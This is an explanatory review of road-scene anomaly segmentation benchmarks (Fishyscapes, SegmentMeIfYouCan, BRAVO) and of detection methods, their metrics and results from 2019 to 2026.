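Fishyscapes Static, one of three Fishyscapes datasets, consists of Cityscapes photographs with objects from the public Pascal VOC collection pasted into them. The organisers chose 12 Pascal classes that Cityscapes lacks, including aeroplanes, cows, bottles and sofas. They gave the objects random sizes and positions, though mammals are more likely to be in the lower half of the picture, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. The hidden test set has 1,000 images, and the public validation set has 30, with different objects. The organisers added artificial fog to some of the images to prevent cheats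 from finding the pasted objects by comparing the test images with the original photographs, which are public.

Fishyscapes Web works the same way but takes its objects from the internet. The organisers planned to renew it every three months. A script searches for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds, and the only manual step is removing unsuitable pictures, such as those with decorative borders.

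Fishyscapes Lost and Found uses real photographs from an older dataset, Lost and Found, which shows objects placed on the road and was recorded with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. The original labels covered only the objects and a rough outline of the road. Blum and colleagues labelled the rest of each picture as well, so that false alarms on buildings would count. They removed scenes in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes contains both. This left 100 validation images and 275 hidden test images, and the two sets were taken in different places.

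The real photographs also provide a check on the artificial ones, because pasting can leave traces such as unnatural edges or colours. A method that only detects these traces would do well on Static and Web but badly on Lost and Found.

The Fishyscapes test data is only partly secret. Blum and colleagues published the list of 12 Pascal classes, so a developer could train on Pascal images of those classes, such as cows and sofas. The original Lost and Found dataset, including its object labels, was already public. Web offers the best protection against training on the test outliers, but its images are artificial.

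### The first Fishyscapes results

Blum and colleagues adapted several families of detectors and ran them on Fishyscapes. The simplest used either the ordinary network's maximum softmax probability or its softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes.

Another family of methods learned from known outliers. Blum and colleagues took these outliers from the "void" pixels of Cityscapes, which belong to none of the 19 classes. One method learned to give void pixels a high-entropy output, like the outlier exposure method for classifiers. The other, called the void classifier, treated void as a twentieth class and used its probability as the anomaly score.

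Bayesian DeepLab runs the network $T$ times on the same image, with different parts switched off at random, and measures how much the runs disagree. If $p^{(t)}$ is the set of class probabilities from run $t$ and $H$ is the entropy, the score of a pixel is

$$S_{\text{MI}} = H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{(t)}\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p^{(t)}\big)$$

If one run gives a pixel a 100% probability of being road and another gives it a 100% probability of being a car, the average is 50% for each class. The average has an entropy of 0.69 and each run has an entropy of zero, so the score is 0.69. If both runs give each class 50%, the score is zero because the runs match, even though the pixel is ambiguous.

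Dirichlet DeepLab predicts a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Training makes this distribution narrow for known pixels and wide for void pixels, and its width is the anomaly score.

The remaining detectors used the network's features. One was a nearest-neighbour score. The other, learned embedding density, was Blum and colleagues' own invention. It trains an invertible function $g$, called a normalising flow, which turns the complicated distribution of training features into a simple Gaussian. The density of a feature vector $z$ is then easy to compute:

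$$\log p(z) = \log p_{\text{Gauss}}(g(z)) + \log\left|\det\frac{dg}{dz}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes space around $z$. A low density means an unusual feature, so the anomaly score is $-\log p(z)$. Blum and colleagues computed this score for several layers of the network and subtracted each layer's average over the training data. They then combined the layers by taking either the minimum, which flags a pixel only if it looks unusual in every layer, or a weighted average with weights fitted to the Lost and Found validation set.

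In the table below, each pair of numbers gives AP and then FPR95, in percent. The last column shows how well the network still segments ordinary Cityscapes scenes, measured by intersection over union (IoU) averaged over the classes. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

| Detector | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 | Lost and Found | Mean IoU |
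|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.5 / 95.0 | 2.6 / 95.0 | 2.8 / 95.0 | 0.3 / 95.0 | 80.3 |
| Maximum softmax | 12.9 / 39.8 | 17.7 / 33.6 | 17.8 / 38.1 | 1.8 / 44.8 | 80.3 |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4 / 39.8 | 23.6 / 33.4 | 23.8 / 37.8 | 2.9 / 44.8 | 80.3 |
| Entropy training on void | 27.5 / 23.6 | 33.8 / 21.8 | 43.9 / 20.6 | 1.7 / 30.6 | 79.0 |
| Void classifier | 45.0 / 19.4 | 52.9 / 13.3 | 56.8 / 14.7 | 10.3 / 22.1 | 70.4 |
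| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7 / 15.5 | 52.1 / 15.9 | 54.7 / 15.3 | 9.8 / 38.5 | 73.8 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3 / 84.6 | 27.7 / 93.6 | 43.6 / 78.2 | 34.3 / 47.4 | 70.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 44.0 / 20.2 | 50.4 / 13.7 | 36.5 / 33.1 | 3.5 / 30.0 | 80.3 |
| Learned density, minimum | 62.1 / 17.4 | 78.9 / 9.3 | 41.9 / 47.1 | 4.3 / 47.2 | 80.3 |
| Learned density, weighted | 57.2 / 13.4 | 73.2 / 6.0 | 40.4 / 26.5 | 4.7 / 24.4 | 80.3 |

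Learned density was clearly the best method on Static and on the March version of Web. For the June version, the organisers collected new objects and blended them in with better colour matching and blur. The AP of learned density's minimum variant fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The nearest-neighbour score also fell, but every other detector did as well as before or better, so the June objects were probably not just harder to detect. The feature-based methods had probably been reacting to traces of pasting, which fits their low AP on real photographs. From January 2020, the organisers also pasted in ordinary Cityscapes objects, such as cars and people, so that signs of pasting no longer identified an anomaly.

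AP was much lower on Lost and Found than on the artificial datasets for nearly every method, partly because its anomalous objects are small and make up only 0.3% of pixels, compared with 2.5% in Static. Rarity doesn't affect FPR95, so that measure helps show whether the photographs are also harder. For the void classifier, FPR95 is only slightly worse on Lost and Found than on Static (22.1% against 19.4%), so rarity may explain most of its fall in AP. For the minimum version of learned density, FPR95 rises from 17.4% to 47.2%, so the real photographs were harder for it. Lost and Found shows housing estates, industrial areas and large car parks, and Blum and colleagues saw many false alarms where the scene looked unlike Cityscapes.

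Dirichlet DeepLab had by far the highest AP on Lost and Found, 34.3%, but it wrongly flagged 47.4% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. On the March version of Web, its FPR95 was hardly better than that of random scores. It was also difficult to train and reduced the network's mean IoU by about ten points, and the void classifier reduced it by a similar amount. Blum and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough for a safety-critical system.

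### CAOS and its faults

Hendrycks and colleagues objected to pasting altogether. They estimated the direction of the light by hand in a Fishyscapes picture and found that it differed between the pasted object and the rest of the scene. The object's orientation can be wrong too. Image forensics, which detects doctored photographs, already has techniques for spotting such inconsistencies, so a detector could find the object without using any information about road scenes.

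The paper that proposed the maximum logit also introduced an alternative, the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation benchmark (CAOS), which has two datasets. StreetHazards contains images from the driving simulator CARLA, with three-dimensional models of unusual objects added before the whole scene was rendered, so the light and shadows are consistent. BDD-Anomaly uses real photographs from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and holds out the rare classes as anomalies, following the same principle as Ahmed and Courville's tests. In the paper's experiments on CAOS, the maximum logit beat all the other detectors.

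The two datasets were meant to offset each other's weaknesses, with varied objects in the simulation and realistic images in BDD-Anomaly, but Chan and colleagues considered simulated scenes, like pasted ones, unrepresentative of real roads. The test part of BDD-Anomaly has 810 images but only three kinds of anomaly: motorcycles, bicycles and trains. All three are also Cityscapes classes, so most segmentation networks have already been trained on them. BDD-Anomaly therefore can't properly test those networks, though it can test one trained only on the remaining BDD100K images.

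Chan and colleagues also found labelling mistakes, with ordinary objects marked as trains or bicycles. The labels were public, so developers could fit their methods to the test. There was also no public leaderboard. Chan and colleagues left BDD-Anomaly out of their experiments because of the mislabelled images and the overlap with Cityscapes.

### The two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues, who included Hermann Blum of Fishyscapes, released SegmentMeIfYouCan in 2021. They used only real photographs and aimed mainly for variety. They counted just 12 different scenes and seven kinds of object in Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Many of its pictures are frames from the same video, so a large number of images can cover only a few different situations.

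The anomaly track uses RoadAnomaly21, a dataset with 100 test images from the web. Each shows a different scene, and together they contain 26 kinds of unusual object. Animals are the only anomalies in 59 images, and vehicles such as rickshaws and jet skis are the only anomalies in 23. Seven images have both, and the other 11 show things like cones and tents. The anomalies vary widely in size and can appear anywhere in the image.

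The labelling rules are based on the 19 Cityscapes classes. Anything that fits one of them is normal. Objects that clearly don't fit are anomalies, unless they are unimportant parts of the background, such as mountains, water or street lights. The organisers mark these background objects and any ambiguous cases as void and leave them out of the evaluation. In one example on the SegmentMeIfYouCan website, a carriage and the horses pulling it are the anomaly, while parasols and a chair in the background and the gaps inside the carriage are void. At least three people checked each labelled image.

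These rules still leave hard cases. For example, whether a detector should flag a van depends on whether vans count as cars, and the definitions of the known classes don't always settle this. Some networks have also already seen odd objects in the void regions of their training images.

The obstacle track avoids the problem by changing the task to one that is also closer to what self-driving requires. A detector has to find anything on the road that a car can't drive over, so a van in the way is an obstacle whatever its class. The drivable surface counts as normal even where it looks different from the rest of the road, and everything outside the road is void.

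The dataset for this track, RoadObstacle21, has 327 test images with 31 kinds of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The organisers put the objects on roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed them from different distances. They chose objects that are absent from Cityscapes so that anomaly detectors could be tested without changes. The dataset therefore tests only part of the task as defined, because a detector that missed a parked car or a pedestrian would not score any lower.

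The test labels for both tracks are secret. Unlike Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan lets participants download the test images and submit their predictions. This is simpler for everyone, but participants can look at the images while developing a method, and somebody could label 100 pictures by hand. The organisers also can't rerun an old method on new images unless they have its code. For practice, they provide ten labelled images for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track. They acknowledge that methods may still overfit to the benchmark, and warn that a good score doesn't certify a system as safe for the road.

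### Counting objects as well as pixels

The largest anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 covers 883,319 pixels and the smallest covers 122. In a pixel metric such as AP, the largest has the same weight as 7,240 anomalies of the smallest size, so a detector could miss most of the small objects and still score well.

Chan and colleagues therefore added metrics that count components. A component is a group of anomalous pixels connected at their sides or corners. The usual test of whether a detector has found an object is the IoU between the true and predicted components. This works badly when one prediction covers two nearby objects, because the pixels on each object count as errors when the prediction is compared with the other.

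Their adjusted measure, sIoU, removes this effect. For a true component $k$, let $P$ be all the pixels of the predicted components that overlap it, and let $O$ be all the pixels that belong to other true components. Then

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap P|}{|k \cup (P \setminus O)|}$$

Suppose a 100-pixel box and a 60-pixel cone stand on the road with a 10-pixel gap between them. The detector marks the box, the cone and the gap as one 170-pixel region.

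| Object | Ordinary IoU | Adjusted IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Box (100 pixels) | 100 / 170 = 0.59 | 100 / (170 − 60) = 0.91 |
| Cone (60 pixels) | 60 / 170 = 0.35 | 60 / (170 − 100) = 0.86 |

The detector found both objects completely, and its only mistake was to include the 10-pixel gap. The adjusted values reflect this, while the ordinary IoU makes the detector look poor, especially on the cone. Chan and colleagues argue that a car needs to know which areas to avoid, and that the number of objects in them matters less. Later, RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) extended the labels of SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found to give each object its own outline.

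False alarms need another measure, because the adjusted IoU starts from the true objects. For each predicted component $\hat{k}$, the positive predictive value is the share of its pixels that are really anomalous:

$$\text{PPV}(\hat{k}) = \frac{|\hat{k} \cap K(\hat{k})|}{|\hat{k}|}$$

where $K(\hat{k})$ is the set of true anomalous pixels in the components that it overlaps. In the example, this is 160 / 170, or 0.94.

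A threshold $\tau$ turns both measures into counts. A true component is a hit (TP) if its sIoU is above $\tau$, and otherwise a miss (FN). A predicted component is a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. The F1 score combines the three:

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

The final metric is the average of F1 over 11 thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. The box and cone are both hits at every threshold, and there are no false alarms, so the averaged F1 is 1. With ordinary IoU it would be 0.52, because the cone would be a miss at the eight highest thresholds and the box at the four highest. If the detector also marked a shadow elsewhere on the road, that false alarm would lower the averaged F1 with the adjusted measure to 4 / 5, or 0.8.

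These metrics require a definite decision about each pixel, while most detectors only produce scores. Unless participants submit their own decisions, the organisers use the threshold that gives the best F1 score over the pixels. The results are therefore somewhat optimistic, because the organisers need the secret labels to find that threshold, whereas a car has to use one set in advance.

By default, the organisers also delete predicted components smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly track and 50 pixels in the obstacle track. This hardly affects the results on RoadAnomaly21, but on RoadObstacle21 the best method's averaged F1 is 54.2% with the deletion and 30.3% without it. The smallest true objects are below these cut-offs, at 122 and 18 pixels respectively, so the deletion can remove correct detections of small objects along with false alarms.

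### Baseline results

Chan and colleagues tested many of the same detectors as Fishyscapes, plus several that reconstruct the image. Image resynthesis generates a new picture from the segmentation network's labels, and a second network detects where it differs from the original. If the segmentation network labels a dog as road, the new picture shows road there, so the dog appears as a difference. SynBoost adds the segmentation network's uncertainty to this comparison. Road inpainting, made for the obstacle track, replaces patches of the road with content predicted from their surroundings and compares the result with the original.

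Maximised entropy applies outlier exposure to segmentation. It briefly retrains the model using images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, as outliers. These images show none of the Cityscapes classes.

| Detector | Anomaly track: AP | FPR95 | Averaged F1 | Obstacle track: AP | FPR95 | Averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 72.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
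| ODIN | 33.1 | 71.7 | 6.0 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Random switching-off (as in Bayesian DeepLab) | 28.9 | 69.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 50.6 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble of networks | 17.7 | 91.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 63.5 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Learned density | 37.5 | 70.8 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
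| Road inpainting | – | – | – | 52.6 | 47.1 | 40.2 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 61.9 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 3.1 | 40.4 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 54.2 |

Maximised entropy won both tracks on every metric. But with the threshold $\tau$ at 0.5, it missed 115 of the 262 anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 and raised about four false alarms per image. On RoadObstacle21 it missed 177 of 388 obstacles, with about one false alarm for every two images. All the detectors had the most trouble with small objects and missed many of them completely.

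Ranking the anomaly track by averaged F1 instead of AP swaps three pairs of adjacent methods, with small differences within each pair. Image resynthesis moves ahead of SynBoost, maximum softmax ahead of Monte Carlo dropout, and the ensemble ahead of the Mahalanobis distance.

The changes are larger on the obstacle track. ODIN moves ahead of image resynthesis, whose AP was 16 points higher. The Mahalanobis distance falls from sixth place to eighth and random switching-off from ninth to last, while learned density climbs from last to ninth. Road inpainting stays third, but its gap to SynBoost shrinks from 18 points of AP to 0.2 points of F1. The F1 gap is this small only when small components are deleted, which is the default. Without the deletion, SynBoost has an F1 of 19.2% and road inpainting 9.3%.

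Road inpainting found more obstacles than any other method. At $\tau = 0.5$ it missed 131, compared with 177 for maximised entropy, but it raised 586 false alarms, compared with 158. F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, but someone who thinks hitting an obstacle is much worse than braking unnecessarily might prefer road inpainting.

Chan and colleagues conclude from the success of maximised entropy that training on outliers is important. The detectors didn't all use the same segmentation network, which complicates the comparison. The void classifier, for example, used an older network with a mean IoU of 80.3% on Cityscapes, compared with 90.3% for the newer one. But maximum softmax and maximised entropy both used the newer architecture, and on the anomaly track maximum softmax had an AP of 28.0% and maximised entropy 85.5%. Retraining on outliers, which reduced the mean IoU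 by only one point, probably accounts for most of that difference, although the two methods also compute their scores differently.

Even when the labels are hidden, developers can train on the same kinds of object that appear in the test, and COCO has many pictures of animals. Maximised entropy had an AP of 92.2% on images with only animals, 79.0% on those with only vehicles, and 51.6% on those with other anomalies. This is weak evidence that the method recognises animals better because it trained on them, since the last group has just 11 images and other detectors also did worse on it. Still, the overall score reflects performance on animals more than on unknown objects in general.

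### Road surfaces, night and snow

Detectors that rely on the statistics of Cityscapes did much worse when the roads looked different. Learned density had an AP of 61.7% on the original Lost and Found test images (excluding those with children or bicycles), but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. Obstacles take up 0.12% of the pixels in both. Lost and Found used the same recording set-up as Cityscapes, while RoadObstacle21 includes gravel, bricks, cracked roads and wet leaves. On RoadObstacle21, learned density marked more than 11,000 false components, about 34 per image.

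Even the better methods did much worse on some road surfaces than on others. Maximised entropy had an AP of 98.6% on gravel, but 43.2% where the sun reflected off a wet road. Road inpainting had an AP of 93.5% on grey asphalt and 21.0% on a cracked road.

The organisers also photographed 85 scenes at night and in snowstorms, but left them out of the main results because they differ so much from the training data. Road inpainting had the highest AP on these images, with 51.2% at night and 55.3% in snowstorms. Maximised entropy, which had won the obstacle track with 85.1%, fell to 41.0% at night and 30.5% in snowstorms.

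## After 2021: how road scores rose and whether the gains held elsewhere

Scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan rose quickly in 2022 and have changed little since. The table gives AP and then FPR95, in percent, measured against the hidden test labels. The 2021 figures come from Chan and colleagues. The rest come from *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), whose method is in the last row.

| Year | Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
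|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Maximised entropy | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| 2022 | RbA | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 |
| 2023 | EAM | 93.8 / 4.1 | 92.9 / 0.5 |
| 2024 | UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| 2024 | PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| 2025 | UEM | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| 2026 | SAFe | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |

UNO's 2024 result is still the best here on the anomaly track. On the obstacle track, AP rose by only 0.4 points between RbA and SAFe, but small changes in FPR95 matter there because obstacles are so rare. At a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, about 27% of the pixels flagged by maximised entropy would be real obstacles, compared with about 88% for SAFe.

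The ranking depends on the metric. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method, ContMAV, ranked first on the leaderboard for FPR95 and averaged F1 but fourth for AP. Object-level scores also leave more room for improvement than pixel-level AP. In RWTH Aachen's relabelled version of the benchmark, which requires a detector to outline each object separately, SAFe's AP is 17.7% on the anomaly images and 41.7% on the obstacle images.

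Progress on Fishyscapes is harder to follow, because papers don't always make clear whether they used the public validation images or the hidden test images. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojir and colleagues, 2025) lists the best AP by any method as 96.8% on Static and 74.8% on Lost and Found, apparently on the hidden images. The best of Blum and colleagues' first detectors had 62.1% and 34.3%. The list may be incomplete, since it gives 94.5% as the best AP on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, below UNO's 96.3%.

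*OoDDINO* (2025) reports a much higher 93.1% on Lost and Found, but its figures for older methods match those labeled as validation results in Wizwand's *Out-of-distribution segmentation on Fishyscapes Lost and Found (val)*, an unofficial score list. In OoDDINO's table, two methods from 2022, DenseHybrid and PEBAL, have APs of 69.8% and 58.8%. Another unofficial list, OpenCodePapers' *anomaly-detection-on-fishyscapes-l-f*, gives them 43.9% and 44.2%. These appear to be hidden-test results, because the list's figures for the original Fishyscapes detectors agree with Blum and colleagues' hidden-test results. If the list is right, DenseHybrid's 11-point lead over PEBAL disappears on the hidden images.

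### Learning from pasted objects

Maximised entropy used whole COCO photographs as outliers. Many later methods cut single objects out of COCO and paste them into Cityscapes scenes, so the network trains on known and unknown things in the same picture. Nobody has to label the pasted objects by hand, because the positions of their pixels are already known. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, Mask2Anomaly, and *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2024) extended it. The Mask2Anomaly network trains for 90,000 ordinary steps and then for 4,000 more with objects pasted from just 300 COCO images.

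PEBAL, short for pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning, gives the network an extra output that means "I abstain". For a pixel whose correct class is $y$, the training loss is

$$-\log\Big(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\Big)$$

where $a$ is a penalty that grows as the pixel's energy falls. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and abstention 0.6. If the pixel looks unfamiliar and $a$ is 2, the loss is 0.69. If it looks familiar and $a$ is 10, the loss is 1.35, so the network has more to gain from finding the right class. On pasted pixels no known class is right, and abstaining is the way to lower the loss. A further loss pushes the energy of pasted pixels up and that of normal pixels down, as Liu and colleagues did for whole images.

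DenseHybrid adds two kinds of evidence together. A small classifier, trained on normal and pasted pixels, estimates the probability that a pixel is an outlier, and the logits supply an energy score:

$$S_{\text{hybrid}}(x) = \log P(\text{outlier} \mid x) + S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

The energy can help when an object looks unlike anything pasted in training. Suppose the classifier gives both a road pixel and a strange object an outlier probability of 1%, whose logarithm is −4.6. If their energies are −10 and −4, their hybrid scores are −14.6 and −8.6, so the object still scores higher.

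The choice of pasted objects can affect the result considerably. Rai and colleagues trained DenseHybrid and Mask2Anomaly on two random sets of 300 COCO images. DenseHybrid's AP varied at least three times as much as Mask2Anomaly's, so a single published score for a method of this kind may partly reflect a lucky sample.

### Scoring whole masks

Detectors that score each pixel separately tend to raise false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects. RbA, EAM, UNO and Mask2Anomaly avoid some of these by building on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that divides the picture into regions and classifies each region as a whole. It proposes a fixed number of masks, 100 in Mask2Anomaly. Mask $n$ has a value $m_n(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly pixel $x$ belongs to it, and a probability $p_n(c)$ for each class $c$, including "no object". The score of a known class at a pixel, and the anomaly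 score that Rai and colleagues derive from it, are

$$L_c(x) = \sum_n p_n(c)\, m_n(x), \qquad S_{\text{mask}}(x) = 1 - \max_c L_c(x)$$

Unlike softmax probabilities over the known classes, these scores don't have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low. Suppose a mask covers a pixel on a dog with a strength of 0.9, and the network gives that mask an 80% probability of "no object" and 10% of "car". The highest score for a known class is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the anomaly score is 0.91. The other pixels in the mask get similar scores, so the dog tends to show up as one region.

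*RbA* (2022), whose name stands for "rejected by all", adds up the class scores instead of taking the largest:

$$S_{\text{RbA}}(x) = -\sum_c \tanh L_c(x)$$

The two rules differ when the network splits its score between known classes. A van that scores 0.45 as a car and 0.45 as a truck gets an $S_{\text{mask}}$ of 0.55, which is fairly anomalous. RbA gives it −0.84, which is less anomalous than the −0.72 it gives a vehicle that scores 0.9 as a car and 0 as everything else.

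Rai and colleagues got poor results when they applied $S_{\text{mask}}$ to the unmodified Mask2Former, so they made three changes. First, they let the network attend to the area outside each mask as well as inside when refining it, because attending only to the inside can make it miss anomalies in the background. Second, they trained it with a loss meant to keep the scores of pasted and normal pixels at least 0.75 apart. Third, to remove false alarms on shapeless "stuff" such as sky or vegetation, they kept anomaly scores only inside masks that the network classifies as road or as a countable object such as a car with a class score above 0.95, and set the score to zero everywhere else.

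On the Lost and Found validation images, the wider attention had a large effect on AP, and the training loss had a large effect on FPR95. Removing "stuff" cut FPR95 by 14.6 points but barely changed AP. That cut comes from a hand-written rule for road scenes, which assumes that anomalies are countable objects.

### Better scores, extra data or a stronger network

These methods differ in several ways at once, so the leaderboard can't show which difference helped. Some experiments by Laskar and colleagues can show this. The team trained several detectors on ISSU, a new set of Indian street scenes, with and without added outliers. RbA and a version of PEBAL used the same architecture and had the same IoU on known classes, which suggests that they shared one trained network and differed mainly in how they computed anomaly scores from its output.

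| Trained and tested on Indian roads | AP / FPR95 without outliers | AP / FPR95 with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 75.7 / 73.4 | 79.1 / 3.9 |
| PEBAL | 69.9 / 9.2 | 64.5 / 4.4 |
| EAM | 77.1 / 5.9 | 76.8 / 4.2 |

Without training on outliers, RbA's scoring gave a higher AP than PEBAL's but a far worse FPR95. Training on outliers lowered FPR95 for all three methods but raised AP only for RbA. In 2021, by contrast, retraining on COCO accounted for most of the gap between maximum softmax and maximised entropy. Mask-based networks seem to need outliers less to reach a high AP, at least when the training and test roads are similar.

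The size of the network also complicates comparisons. Rai and colleagues retrained the competing mask methods on the same data with the same ResNet-50 feature extractor and found that Mask2Anomaly performed best on average. Laskar and colleagues found that it performed worst of the mask methods on ISSU, with an AP of 32.0%, but they kept its ResNet-50 while the other methods used larger Swin transformers. The change of dataset could also explain some of the reversal.

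PixOOD and SAFe depend heavily on pretraining. They take features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, large networks that learned from huge collections of unlabelled images, and leave those networks unchanged. Like Blum and colleagues' learned density, SAFe uses normalising flows, but it estimates the density of a feature vector $z$ for each known class and then combines the classes according to how common they are:

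$$p(z) = \sum_y p(z \mid y)\, P(y)$$

SAFe adds up the normalised densities from three sets of features and flags places where the total is low. Another pretrained model, SAM3, then divides the picture into segments. SAFe averages the anomaly scores within each segment, and gives the lowest score to anything SAM3 finds when prompted with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky".

Delić and colleagues tested these parts on validation images from Fishyscapes and RoadAnomaly, an earlier set of 60 web images. With the flow and network design unchanged, replacing a network trained on ImageNet labels with DINOv3 raised the average AP from 51.9% to 68.7%. Giving the flow class information added about 11 points. Combining features from two networks brought the average to 82.5%, and SAM3 raised it to 91.5%.

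Learned density had an AP of 0.8% on the obstacle track in 2021, while SAFe, which uses the same basic idea, has 95.5%. Better pretrained features probably explain much of the gain, though SAFe also uses class information and SAM3.

SAM3 helped older methods too. It raised PixOOD's AP on Lost and Found from 40.6% to 73.1%, and UNO's from 81.8% to 89.1%. On the same images, it raised SAFe's AP from 60.4% to 81.3% but worsened its FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. If SAM3 mistakes an object for part of the road, SAFe gives that object the lowest score in the image. Deep potholes, which count as anomalies in ISSU, would clearly be at risk of this error.

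### Pasted objects and real ones

Static has pasted objects, while Lost and Found has real ones, so comparing them gives some idea of how well the gains carry over. The scores are AP and FPR95 on what appear to be the validation images. Those for the first four methods come from OoDDINO, and the rest come from Delić and colleagues.

| Method | Static (pasted) | Lost and Found (real) |
|---|---|---|
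| SynBoost | 66.4 / 25.6 | 60.6 / 31.0 |
| Maximised entropy | 72.9 / 13.6 | 41.3 / 37.7 |
| DenseHybrid | 76.2 / 4.2 | 69.8 / 5.1 |
| PEBAL | 92.1 / 1.5 | 58.8 / 4.8 |
| PixOOD | 96.6 / 0.2 | 40.6 / 8.9 |
| UNO | 98.0 / 0.04 | 81.8 / 1.3 |
| SAFe | 99.6 / 0.004 | 81.3 / 11.0 |

Every method does worse on the real objects. AP falls partly because anomalies are rarer in Lost and Found. With its threshold set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, PEBAL would have a precision of about 60% on Static. If its false-alarm rate stayed the same, the rarity of anomalies would reduce that to 15% on Lost and Found. But the false-alarm rate also tripled, so precision would be about 5%.

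Methods that train on pasted objects might learn to recognise traces of pasting. This could explain why PEBAL beats DenseHybrid by 16 points on Static but loses to it by 11 on Lost and Found. However, DenseHybrid also trains on artificial outliers, and PixOOD, which doesn't train on outliers, has the biggest gap in the table. Delić and colleagues point out that PixOOD's network processes images in patches, which makes small objects hard to locate, and the objects in Lost and Found are small.

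Mask2Anomaly shows a similar gap. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that Mask2Anomaly's AUROC, which isn't affected by how rare anomalies are, is 98.3% on Static and 93.6% on Lost and Found, while its AP on Lost and Found is 46.0%. The paper labels these as validation results, but OpenCodePapers lists the same 46.0% among figures that match the hidden test. The paper's own method, VL-Anomaly, uses Mask2Anomaly's backbone and adds guidance from a model trained on images and text. It raised AP on Lost and Found to 69.5%, but AUROC on Static by only 0.4 points.

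Success on one set of real photographs doesn't guarantee success on another. In *Maskomaly*, Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023) found that ordinary mask networks already produce some masks that pick out anomalies, and used those masks for detection without training on outliers. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Maskomaly has an AP of about 93% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track. The same paper's figures imply an AP below 25% on Lost and Found.

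### Bad weather and the BRAVO challenge

The 2024 BRAVO challenge scored segmentation models on unknown objects and difficult conditions together. Entrants had to submit a class and a confidence for every pixel (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*). The test images included real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and the SegmentMeIfYouCan photographs. The organisers also altered Cityscapes images by adding raindrops on the lens, light flares or unknown objects, or by replacing the road and pavement with random backgrounds.

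The semantic score $S$ measures whether the model labels known classes correctly and is less confident where it makes mistakes. The OOD score $O$ measures whether the model is less confident on unknown objects. The final index is their harmonic mean, $2SO/(S+O)$, which is low if either score is low.

| Entry (Cityscapes training only) | Index | Semantic | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear layer | 77.9 | 69.8 | 88.1 |
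| PixOOD with a separate segmentation network | 61.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| SegFormer (baseline) | 47.1 | 45.3 | 49.2 |
| RbA (baseline) | 37.7 | 27.7 | 59.2 |

RbA had the highest OOD score of the organisers' baselines but a very low semantic score. The likely reason is its confidence values, since a plain Mask2Former of the same size labelled pixels about as accurately as SegFormer. When the organisers used the Mask2Former's confidence to separate its correctly labelled pixels from its mislabelled ones, the AUROC was 47%, slightly worse than chance.

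The winning team, from Eindhoven University of Technology, found the same conflict when it changed only the last part of its network, replacing the linear layer on its largest DINOv2 model with a Mask2Former decoder. The change raised the score on SegmentMeIfYouCan images from 88.2 to 94.4 but lowered the score in bad weather from 67.7 to 49.1, although the labels across the challenge's semantic tests were slightly more accurate.

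Across the submissions, scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan had almost no correlation with scores in fog (−0.03), rain (−0.04) or snow (0.03), and a weak one with scores at night (0.37). The weather images tested how well models handled known classes, while the SegmentMeIfYouCan images tested only unknown objects, so the result doesn't show that detectors of unknown objects fail in bad weather. It does mean that a high rank on the leaderboard is a poor predictor of whether a model can detect that it has mislabelled a car in fog.

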